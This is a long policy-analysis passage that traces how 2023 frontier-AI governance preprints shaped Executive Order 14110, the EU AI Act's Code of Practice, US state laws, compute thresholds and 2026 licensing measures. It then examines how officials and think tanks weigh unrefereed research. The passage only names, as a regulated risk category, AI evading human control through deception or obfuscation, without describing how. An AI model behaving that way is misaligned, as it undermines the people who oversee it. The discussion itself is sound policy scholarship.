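The best textual evidence of a link is in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly by their capabilities. Three of the capabilities it gave as examples closely match three of the four in the July paper.

| July 2023 paper | Executive Order 14110 |
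| --- | --- |
| Allowing a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons | Making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm | Powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws |
| "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
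| Highly persuasive, personalised disinformation | No equivalent |

Biological weapons and cyberattacks were widely cited risks in 2023, so those matches are weak evidence by themselves. The phrase about deception is much more distinctive, and two groups are unlikely to have independently written "through means of deception" followed by "obfuscation". Somebody who worked on the order had probably read the paper, a draft of it, or another text from the same people.

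The order borrowed the phrase but did not adopt the policy. It required developers to tell the government how they were training and protecting these models, and to share the results of safety tests. It gave officials no new power to stop a release. In January 2024, Anderljung and Anton Korinek, two of the July paper's lead authors, called for governments to step up their efforts, with strong oversight as well as reporting.

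President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the clearest trace of the July paper's wording in US federal policy lasted less than fifteen months.

### Testing by governments, and the authors who joined them

The UK government set up a public body to run dangerous capability evaluations. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes it as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, later reported that it had tested four large language models, carried out several tests before release and begun joint work with its American counterpart. It depended on companies for access, so the arrangement was weaker than the compulsory outside testing considered in the 2023 papers.

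Several authors of the two papers worked in or advised government.

| Author | Paper | Official role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jade Leung | Both | Chief technology officer of the British institute, and later the prime minister's AI adviser |
| Markus Anderljung | Both | Vice-chair of a working group on the EU's Code of Practice |
| Yoshua Bengio | May | Adviser to the British taskforce that became the institute, and chair of another Code of Practice working group |
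| Paul Christiano | May | Adviser to the same taskforce, and later head of AI safety at the US institute |
| Eric Horvitz | July | Member of President Biden's science advisory council |
| Kevin Wolf | July | Head of export administration at the US Commerce Department under President Obama |

Leung joined the British institute after co-writing a paper about dangerous capability evaluations, and then helped to run a body that carried them out. This is good evidence that she took the idea into government, although she had worked on AI governance for years and could have done so without the paper. Wolf's government job ended long before 2023, so he brought official experience to the paper.

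The idea of testing also came from other sources. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 before the May paper appeared, and leading companies promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models. The British government credits those promises for six of its nine practices. The White House announced the promises only 15 days after the July paper appeared, so negotiations had almost certainly begun before that paper. Another of the nine practices, "responsible capability scaling", closely resembles a policy that Anthropic published in September 2023. The companies are a more direct source than the preprints for most of the nine practices.

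### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, is probably the closest of these texts to what the July paper proposed. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer and, if necessary, restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. In the July paper's terms, this is enforcement by a supervisory authority, one step below licensing.

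These provisions resemble the paper's proposals, but the evidence that the paper led to them is weak. The European Parliament had adopted its own rules for foundation models in June 2023, before the paper was public. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the EU scrambling to adapt its act to generative models, which legislators might have done after the success of ChatGPT even if no one had posted a preprint.

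Anderljung and Bengio helped lead the drafting of the 2025 Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the act. The code names four risks that developers should examine in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These match the July paper's four examples fairly well, with manipulation in place of disinformation. The code also makes outside evaluation the normal practice, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers who can't find a suitable evaluator.

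Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the act are mandatory. The code went through several drafts in consultation with companies, governments and campaign groups, so the two men could not simply write their preferences into it. Still, it has the strongest personal link of any text here, because an author of both papers was helping to lead the group that wrote the official rules on the same subject.

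### Where the legal compute thresholds came from

The July paper gave 10^26 operations only as an example. Within four months the number was in a presidential order, and it later became the standard American threshold.

| Text | Threshold | Main consequence for the developer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
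| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Evaluate the model, reduce risks and report incidents | In force |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | Follow a safety plan, accept audits and be able to shut the model down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | In force |
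| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26, with a similar revenue test after amendment | Similar to SB 53 | Signed in December 2025 |

An official could have arrived at the same number independently, so the match is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Epoch AI put the training compute of GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who wanted to cover the next generation and leave out existing models would naturally choose the next power of ten, 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues give the same reason in a footnote, saying that 10^26 would probably exceed the compute used to train any model so far. The EU's lower number also has a simple explanation, which is that it was low enough to include GPT-4.

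The idea of using compute as a measure also predated the July paper. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models to regulate, although he would have preferred to define dangerous capabilities. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had also told senators that regulation should consider the compute used for a model. The July paper quotes Matheny and cites Altman's hearing.

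RAND also had a more direct route, as Politico reported in December 2023 that it had helped to draft Biden's order. If so, private advice explains the threshold better than an appendix to a preprint does. The preprint could still have had an influence, because the advisers may have read it, but private conversations rarely leave a record that outsiders can compare with the final text. The distinctive phrase about deception is easier to connect with the paper than the threshold is.

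SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a cost of $100 million. The July paper's appendix put the computing cost of a model that size at nearly $100 million or more. Legislators could have taken the number of operations from Biden's order and the cost from anyone who knew the price of chips, so this similarity also doesn't show that the bill drew on the paper.

Governments followed the proposed number more closely than they addressed the doubts about it. The July paper suggested that a threshold might fall automatically as algorithms improve, but none of these texts includes a formula for lowering it. The EU lets the Commission change the threshold, and California requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions. These safeguards are weaker than an automatic adjustment because someone has to act on them.

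### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 1047 would have gone further than asking for information by forbidding developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That is close to the strictest level in the July paper's scheme for release decisions. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Hooker had made much the same objection to compute thresholds a few months earlier, but many of the bill's opponents were also making it by then, so Newsom could have raised it without her paper.

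He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of harmful incidents and outside assessment of models. It also recommended combining compute with other measures when deciding whom to regulate. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's lead writers, had given feedback on the July 2023 paper, but this connection is weak because 34 other people had too.

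SB 53 names the expert group in its opening findings, a rare explicit reference in a statute. California adopted the group's advice on transparency, whistleblowers and incident reports, and added the revenue test. But the law still defines a frontier model by compute alone and doesn't require outside audits. A reader who saw only the reference could easily think that legislators had accepted the whole report.

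New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. As the legislature passed it in June 2025, it would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to SB 53. Both states kept the duty to publish a safety plan but dropped the duty to withhold a dangerous model. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, a much milder rule than the 2023 paper suggested might be necessary.

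### Licensing and the testimony that came before the paper

The July paper deserves less credit as a source for licensing than for any of the other proposals. At the same May 2023 hearing, Altman asked for an agency that would license the most capable models. Matheny had already told senators that the country needed "a licensing regime". The July paper also cites a January 2022 poll in which 52% of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance.

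Industry could also make its case in Senate hearings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the Senate subcommittee's six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, where 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. A senator who knew about licensing in 2023 had probably heard of it from a witness rather than from a preprint.

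Altman's testimony and the preprint overlap as explanations, though, because both could have come from the same thinking inside OpenAI. Two of the paper's main writers worked there and may have discussed licensing with colleagues long before he testified. Think tanks then used the published paper in briefings and announcements. For instance, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch* used it to call for independent government regulation in Britain. Jess Whittlestone, one of the paper's six lead authors, worked at the Centre.

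None of this produced a licence. Biden's order, the British summit papers, SB 53 and the final RAISE Act all left licensing out.

### Early access and de facto licensing in 2026

Licensing came up again after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.

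The order keeps the idea of testing for dangerous capabilities but limits it to cyberattacks. It drops the compute threshold, which answers one of Hooker's objections. However, its threshold is classified, so developers can't check it before they start training. The July paper had called for a threshold that developers could check in advance.

Lobbying affected the order more visibly than any preprint did. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. BGR is a lobbying firm, but the final period of 30 days is consistent with its account.

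The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and reportedly received approval for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does on its own.

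Adam Conner wrote that article and made a similar case in Lawfare, so the two count as one opinion. The later piece, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), pointed out that the administration had still not published its framework, leaving outsiders unsure which models it covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments. But in *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics, also called the programme a de facto system of licensing or preapproval. The description seems fair, since a company that needs the government's agreement before a launch is in much the same position as one that needs a licence.

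The legal basis for these proposals is doubtful. Heath argues that mandatory licensing would need authority from Congress, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether the export rules fit models used over the internet. A Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

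Anderljung and colleagues imagined a developer earning a licence by meeting known safety standards, with checks on the government's power. They also warned that "narrow political interests" could abuse the power to restrict AI. Conner worries about the same danger, that officials could secretly favour one company or political party. The 2026 system looks more like this abuse than the licensing Anderljung and colleagues proposed, and the discovery of a model's hacking abilities explains its timing much better than a three-year-old paper does.

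### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress has moved closer to the July proposal than the White House has. In June 2026, lawmakers released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have given the federal centre that evaluates AI systems a permanent legal basis, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, which threatened the laws that states had just passed.

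The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft in July. Its first version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, but also overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A revised version is now one of three main proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

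| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | Approval and safety standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding government standards, and power to block a release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standards, but power to block dangerous models |

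The MONITOR Act is the closest to the July paper's licence to deploy. The SAFE AI Act is closer to the paper's ideas for regulating development, because evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. It would also let the government limit how quickly capabilities grow between models. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers avoid large jumps in capability, but as a safety practice rather than a legal power for the government.

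These similarities do not show that lawmakers drew on the preprint. By late 2026, lawmakers also had three years of state bills, the EU's rules and the government's own treatment of Anthropic to draw on, all of them closer sources than the preprint. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

Outside audits may begin before any of the bills takes effect. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, and only one Republican has backed it so far.

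## Whether officials give less weight to unrefereed work

Officials can discount a paper for lacking peer review only if they notice that it hasn't been refereed. Whether they should discount it depends partly on what it claims, because refereeing tests some claims much better than others. Research on how officials use evidence has mostly dealt with subjects such as schools and taxes, not AI, but it gives some idea of what officials notice and what persuades them. The written rules on evidence show how much freedom they have to rely on preprints.

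### What regulators receive

When a US federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can send it a written comment. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington examined the evidence in comments about AI. They collected the comments from 40 dockets at ten agencies. A docket is the public file an agency opens for each proposal or request, and they included only those that led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. After removing comments shorter than two pages and near-identical ones from mass campaigns, they had 2,664 left.

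They used a language model to extract the citations, then classified each research article by its status on the day of the comment, so a paper that a journal accepted a month later still counted as a preprint. They checked 180 papers by hand and found that 94% were classified correctly.

Preprints made up 1,867 of the 4,451 citations to research articles, or 41.9%. The share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups. But Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of commenter after accounting for comment length and for organisations that commented more than once. Companies were about as likely as universities to cite preprints when they cited research.

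Of the 921 different preprints, 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. That share will probably rise, because many of the others were recent. An official who ignored every preprint would have ignored those 401 papers, some perhaps only because the comment arrived a few months before they were accepted.

The comments differ more in how often organisations cited their own research.

| Commenter | Citations to research | To the organisation's own research | Share of those that were preprints |
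| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 748 | 117 | 64.1% |
| Civil society groups | 1,302 | 179 | 48.6% |
| Universities | 1,146 | 462 | 38.5% |
| Trade associations | 443 | 7 | 28.6% |
| Government bodies | 173 | 27 | 18.5% |

Companies cited their own preprints only 75 times (64.1% of 117 citations), while universities cited theirs 178 times, so the percentage for companies doesn't mean that they are filling the dockets with their own unrefereed papers. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that companies most often refer to their own research, which doesn't match their table. They describe the comparison of commenters as exploratory, and unlike their main analysis, it doesn't adjust for comment length or repeat commenters.

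Preprints made up about 7% of the 26,540 sources cited in the comments to regulators, while websites made up more than half. For anyone worried about officials relying on unrefereed material, websites are probably the first place to look, even though few people would mistake them for journal articles.

The study measures only what commenters submit, so it doesn't show what officials believe or how they use the comments. Even an agency's own citations to comments are a poor guide to their influence. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. A survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives a little more reason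 to think evidence matters, since they said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

### Whether the rules allow officials to rely on preprints

The main American rule on peer review is a bulletin from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and regulations. OMB issued it in December 2004, and the Federal Register (2005) printed it the next month. The bulletin requires agencies to have specialists review important scientific information before publishing it as their official view.

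The bulletin doesn't directly cover studies by companies, universities or other outsiders, so officials can read and discuss any preprint. It applies when an agency adopts the findings. For example, it would apply if the Commerce Department wanted to justify a licensing rule with a preprint's finding that models above a certain compute threshold are dangerous.

1. The department would first decide whether to present the finding as its own. If it only listed the preprint among the views it had received, it would not need a review.
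2. If it adopted the finding, it would ask whether this would have a "clear and substantial impact" on important policies or private decisions. A finding that justified licensing almost certainly would.
3. It would then arrange a review suited to the novelty and complexity of the science. If the finding were part of a broader scientific assessment that was controversial, set a precedent or could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, the department would have to name the reviewers and publish their report with its response.
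4. When it issued the rule, it would certify in the official record that it had followed the bulletin.

The department could therefore rely on a preprint, but it would need to organise the peer review itself. A journal article might need further review too. The bulletin warns that journals vary a lot in how closely they check papers, and that referees may not have examined a question that matters to the agency, such as how uncertain a finding is. It accepts major findings from the US National Academy of Sciences much more readily.

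The bulletin also tells agencies to examine reviewers' financial ties to regulated businesses. An OpenAI employee could help write the preprint but might be an unsuitable reviewer for it.

Reviewers under the bulletin assess the science and leave the policy to the government. They could say whether the evidence linked compute to danger, but not how much danger the public should accept or whether licensing was a good response. This division is sensible for papers like "Frontier AI Regulation", which mix science and policy, but it means that such a paper's central recommendation could become part of a federal rule without any specialist formally reviewing it.

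The bulletin has many exceptions. Agencies can skip the review for urgent health and safety information, most decisions on individual licences, and some national security matters where it would interfere with secrecy or speed. An agency head can also waive or postpone it for a compelling reason. The bulletin binds only federal agencies, so it did not apply when lawmakers in California and New York chose their compute thresholds.

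President Trump added another set of rules in May 2025 with Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order lists nine features of "Gold Standard Science", one of which is unbiased peer review. Officials can still use preprints, because the order tells them to weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance. Peer review is one of several things they must consider, along with study design, fitness for purpose, replicability, and the transparency and reliability of the data. A preprint of a well-designed study with open data could therefore count for more than a poor journal article.

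Another part of the order could be a bigger obstacle to the 2023 proposals. It says officials should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where they are legally required or otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. An official could object on these grounds to Shevlane and colleagues' deliberately pessimistic assumption about misuse, even if the paper had passed peer review.

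The order also has limited reach over frontier AI. For actions related to national security, foreign affairs or the military, the head of each agency decides how far it applies. The government's classified cyber test and its use of export controls on AI models in 2026 probably fall under this exception. The order doesn't govern the non-scientific parts of a decision, such as how to trade safety against cost.

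The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's guidance on carrying out the order (OSTP, 2025) is even narrower on peer review. It defines the requirement as independent evaluation of research proposals and of manuscripts reporting federally supported research. Most of its instructions on peer review cover awarding grants and contracts. It doesn't mention preprints, and a paper that company and think tank staff wrote without federal money falls outside its definition.

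Political appointees enforce these rules, which has raised concerns about political influence, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, has defended the arrangement as democratic. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, has accused the EPA of applying the standards selectively. Its *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression* reports that the EPA used the peer review record of an existing formaldehyde assessment to justify a new risk calculation, then said the new draft didn't need peer review. UCS is a strong critic of the administration, but the rules leave room for this kind of choice.

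The U.S. Congress may change the standard again. The *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*, which the House passed in February 2026, would require agencies to use the best reasonably available evidence that is "fit-for-purpose" when they rely on influential information. It doesn't mention peer review, but it would make agencies publish the critical facts behind a rule and cite their other sources, with exceptions for protected information. That would make it much easier to find out when a preprint had contributed to a federal rule.

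British and European guidance does not prevent officials from using preprints either. Under the UK government's 2010 guidelines on scientific advice, departments should be clear about how much peer review or quality assurance emerging findings have had. The government's *Aqua Book* calls for checks in proportion to the risks of an analysis. The European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* call for the best available evidence, and a board scrutinises the Commission's impact assessments. The 2010 advice is probably the most useful for preprints, because it helps the next reader notice how much review they have had.

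### How officials weigh research

These rules leave much to individual judgement, and experiments offer some evidence on how officials use it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest of these experiments, conducted in Brazil with an association of municipal governments.

In one experiment, 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. Each then had a chance to buy the result of a real study with prize-draw tickets, and on average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. They would give up more for a large study than a small one, but had no clear preference for studies from countries with incomes closer to Brazil's. Learning the result moved their estimates towards it on average, although about a quarter of the officials didn't change theirs.

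The other experiment tested whether research changed policy. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute talk about reminder letters to taxpayers, which earlier studies had found effective. About 38% of the invited mayors went. One to two years later, 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group were using such letters, and a mayor's attendance at the talk had raised the likelihood of using them by 10 percentage points.

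This is good evidence that research can change what governments do, at least when the policy is cheap and a trusted organisation presents it. But Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well. The officials in the first experiment learned only the location and sample size of each study before deciding what to pay, so the experiment can't show whether they would have cared about peer review.

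Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, give a more exact account of what it means to discount a study. They start with a standard formula for combining an old estimate with a new result:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (result − old estimate),

where *k* = *v*₀ / (*v*₀ + *v*₁). Here *v*₀ measures the official's uncertainty about the old estimate, and *v*₁ measures the uncertainty of the study. The less reliable the study, the smaller *k* becomes and the less the official's estimate should move.

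Suppose an official expects a testing rule to prevent 10% of serious AI incidents, and a study puts the figure at 30%. If the official considers the study as reliable as the old estimate, *k* is one half and the new estimate is 20%. If the official learns that the study is a preprint and therefore triples *v*₁, *k* falls to one quarter and the new estimate is 15%. An official who doesn't notice that the study is a preprint will stay at 20%.

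Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people at or through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, of whom 21% were government policymakers and the rest were researchers and staff of aid organisations. Participants predicted the effects of development programmes, saw results with different margins of error, and then revised their predictions. All three groups tended to respond more to good news than to bad, and to give too little weight to the margins of error. Together, these habits could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would give, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow.

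People who pay too little attention to a margin of error might do the same with a lack of peer review. But the same study found that people took better account of reliability when they saw a sample size instead of a confidence interval. A note that a paper is unrefereed is at least as easy to understand as a sample size, so officials might respond to it well, though no one in the study saw such a note.

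*Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 172 policymakers and aid staff were asked to choose between pairs of hypothetical programmes for raising school enrolment. Each programme came with a study's result, method and margin of error, and the country or region where the study took place. Some also came with a local expert's recommendation.

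Policymakers would accept an effect about 5.4 percentage points smaller if it came with the expert's recommendation, and about 6.4 points smaller if the study was from their own country instead of another region. These are large differences, since the median effect of one popular kind of programme is 5.1 points, but the estimates are rough (the 5.4 figure has a standard error of about 3). The policymakers showed no clear preference for randomised experiments, although the aid staff did.

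The American education officials in a study by Nakajima (2021) preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to observational studies. If officials often overlook a study's method, which affects how far they can trust the result, they may also overlook whether the study has been refereed.

For AI policy, the preference for a local expert may matter more than the findings about study quality. An official who heard the case for testing from Jade Leung or Yoshua Bengio in person might have given it a lot of weight without asking where the paper was published. This is only a guess, because the experiment was about schools.

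Officials may also be stricter with evidence they dislike. *Biased Policy Professionals* describes experiments with staff of the World Bank and Britain's former aid department. The most striking problem was confirmation bias, with people's ideology affecting how they dealt with evidence. Group discussion seemed to reduce some of the biases. An official who already opposes licensing could treat the lack of peer review as a serious flaw in the July 2023 paper but overlook it in Jeremy Howard's web essay, which no journal refereed either.

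### What readers make of the word "preprint"

The word "preprint" makes readers more cautious only if they know what it means. Tobias Wingen and colleagues tested this in *Caution, Preprint!* (2022), with five studies of non-scientists in Germany and the United States. In the first two, participants found results from preprints as credible as results from peer-reviewed articles. In the next two, participants also read an explanation of peer review, and they rated preprints as less credible. A shorter explanation had the same effect in the fifth study.

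The participants were willing to discount preprints but needed to know why they should. Officials are probably more familiar with preprints than these non-scientists but less familiar than professional researchers. A science adviser with a doctorate will know what a preprint is, while a lawyer drafting a bill may not.

Preprint servers differ in how clearly they warn readers that papers are unrefereed. medRxiv, the main server for medical preprints, warns that its papers have not passed peer review and should not guide clinical practice. arXiv doesn't put a comparable warning on its AI governance papers. Officials may see only an arXiv identifier in the margin when they receive a paper by email, or only a footnote when they read about it in a public comment.

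The findings of Wingen and colleagues suggest that authors could easily improve a preprint by adding a sentence explaining that no referee has checked it. For a coalition paper, it would be more helpful to also list who commented on it and which parts they read.

### Preprints in pandemic policy documents

The COVID-19 pandemic gave officials an unusually strong reason to read preprints, because people could die during the months it took a journal to publish. Nicholas Fraser and colleagues (2021) counted more than 125,000 scientific articles about COVID-19 in the first ten months, about a quarter of them preprints. They also found that public bodies cited COVID-19 preprints during the emergency, in documents from the World Health Organization, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, and the British Parliament's science office.

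Officials may still have treated unrefereed work differently from refereed work. In *Coevolution of policy and science during the pandemic* (2021), Yian Yin and colleagues studied a much larger collection of policy documents and found that many drew on recent, peer-reviewed and influential research. International organisations made most of the citations, and national governments largely got their science through these organisations.

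One explanation is that officials looked for peer-reviewed papers and gave them more weight. But good papers are more likely to get into well-known journals and to be useful to officials, so the same pattern could appear even if officials never checked whether a paper was peer-reviewed. A fair test would compare preprints and journal articles of similar quality on the same question.

The pandemic is also an imperfect guide to AI policy. Health agencies employ many people who can assess a clinical trial, and the World Health Organization filtered research for governments that couldn't assess it themselves. In 2023, few officials could assess a paper on dangerous capability evaluations, and no comparable body existed for AI. Newer efforts such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report now do part of this job. An official who relies on their summaries may use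 a preprint's findings without seeing the preprint, and has to trust that someone else took its lack of peer review into account.

### When a discount makes sense

How much officials should discount a preprint depends partly on what they use it for. They should give less weight to an experimental result, such as a finding that a model can help an untrained person make a pathogen, until a specialist has checked it. Peer review matters less for a recommendation to license developers, and officials would do better to consider who would bear the costs and who disagrees.

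A refereed study of a 2024 model may be sound but give little information about a model released in late 2026. A preprint that tests the newer model could be better evidence, even if an official gives it much less weight for being unrefereed. An official with a few weeks could also ask two or three specialists to read the preprint, much as the OMB bulletin requires for findings that an agency adopts. That would be faster than waiting for a journal, and the official could ask them about the exact claim that the policy depends on.

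How much less weight officials give a preprint should also depend on how often referees would have caught a serious error, and on what happens if the paper is wrong. A duty to report test results is fairly cheap and easy to repeal, so a government could reasonably introduce one based on a few good preprints. A licensing system can keep companies out of a market for years, so officials should want the main factual claims behind it checked before they build one.

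## Review at think tanks and journals compared with preprints

Several organisations that advise governments review their own reports before releasing them, so officials can get checked evidence without waiting for a journal. The strictest reviews can block a report's release, while others let authors ignore every comment. Readers usually can't tell which kind of review a report has had.

### The National Academies

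In the United States, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine have an unusually formal procedure. A committee of volunteer experts writes each study, usually for a sponsor. Under the National Academies' guidelines, the draft then goes through several steps:

1. All the authors confirm that they are satisfied with the draft.
2. The Academies, not the authors, recruit independent experts with a range of views, according to the National Academy of Engineering.
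3. These reviewers read the whole draft and send written comments, which the authors see without the reviewers' names.
4. The authors revise the draft. One or two outside experts, called monitors, judge whether the authors have dealt with the comments properly, and can ask for more changes.
5. The Academies' Office of Peer Review decides whether to sign off. Until it does, nobody may release the report or its findings, even to the sponsor.

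No single reviewer can veto a report, but the monitors and the office can hold it back. The Academies name the reviewers when the report comes out but keep their comments confidential. According to a notice in one report, the National Academies neither asked the reviewers to endorse its conclusions nor showed them the final draft. A reviewer's name therefore means about as little as a name on a coalition paper with a disclaimer, although readers do know that somebody checked the authors' replies to the comments.

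The Academies ask reviewers whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. Each recommendation should be addressed to a body with the power to carry it out. If a recommendation rests mainly on a value judgement, the authors should say so and give their reasons. Following that last rule would have improved "Frontier AI Regulation", which often puts forecasts, measurements and judgements about acceptable risk in the same paragraph.

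But the National Academies might have refused to produce that paper at all. Their *Principles and Practices that Guide Our Work* commits them to avoiding sponsors who might seem to be advocates and projects that would require value judgements or look like advocacy. Under these rules, they could probably study how well training compute predicts a model's abilities, but it would be much harder for them to make a case for licensing AI developers. Their reports are reliable partly because they leave some of the most contested questions to other people.

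In its bulletin on peer review, the US Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to adopt or adapt the Academies' policies on selecting committee members when they choose reviewers from outside government.

### RAND, Brookings and CSET

Think tanks publish less about how they review their work. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, last revised in 2022, describes six qualities its research should have, including rigour, transparency and legitimacy. RAND applies the standards at the start of a project, during it and when reviewers assess the finished product. The standards don't specify who picks the reviewers, whether they are anonymous or whether they can stop publication. RAND also screens projects for conflicts of interest, requires staff to disclose their interests and names the funders of published research, according to its *Research Integrity*.

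Brookings, another large American think tank, gives its authors more control. Its policies on independence give scholars final authority over their methods, conclusions and presentation, and Brookings takes no institutional positions. It has a Quality Review Policy, but its public summary of research policies mentions this only in a rule about using AI tools. The Scoville Fellowship's *Brookings Institution*, a listing for job applicants, describes the foreign policy programme's publications as peer-reviewed.

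Brookings is more open about money. Its *Donor Guidelines* rule out proprietary research and anonymous gifts from companies or governments. Its *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Policy for Outside Contributors* (2025) includes a form on which outside authors must disclose their funding, financial interests above $10,000, other positions and recent lobbying. They must also say whether anyone outside Brookings had a right to review the work before its release. Coalition papers would benefit from disclosing this too, because readers can't tell from a title page whether an AI company had to approve what its employees wrote.

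The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studies AI and national security. Its *Funding Policy* requires staff to declare outside interests. Managers record these in a register and check them twice a year and whenever a project begins. Someone with a conflict may have to disclose it in the report or leave the project. These rules don't cover peer review, though CSET's reports often thank people by name for their comments.

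CSET also lists its donors. Open Philanthropy has given more than $10 million, Google.org between $1 million and $10 million, and Microsoft, Apple, Scale AI and Nvidia smaller amounts. An official can see from the list that companies with an interest in AI policy help pay for CSET's work, which is a reason to look for a second opinion.

Think tanks that use peer review may not have written rules for it. A study of ten think tanks in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, cited by the website On Think Tanks, found that nine had peer review but only four had a written policy.

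The amount of review can also depend on the type of document. RTI Press's *Information and Instructions for Reviewers* requires at least two formal reviews for most publications, with experts from inside and outside the institute, but only one for a policy brief, which a busy official is more likely to read.

### Coalition preprints and the International AI Safety Report

A coalition writing a preprint invites people to comment on a draft and then decides which comments to accept. GovAI's large papers from 2023 were reviewed this way. The paper on open release thanks people for comments, but a reader can't tell what each of them read or whether the authors took their advice.

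In his review of the July 2023 paper, Jeremy Howard warned about concentrated power. An independent monitor could have sent the draft back for a fuller answer to that warning, but nobody had the authority to do so.

This freedom also has advantages. Authors can ignore a reviewer who has misunderstood the paper or wants them to cut anything unusual. They can also publish while a decision is still open.

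The International AI Safety Report has stronger outside review than a preprint but weaker review than an Academies study. Governments and international organisations nominate its advisory panel, so the writers don't choose all of their critics. But the independent experts who wrote the 2025 edition had full discretion over its content, so the panel could give advice but couldn't veto what they wrote.

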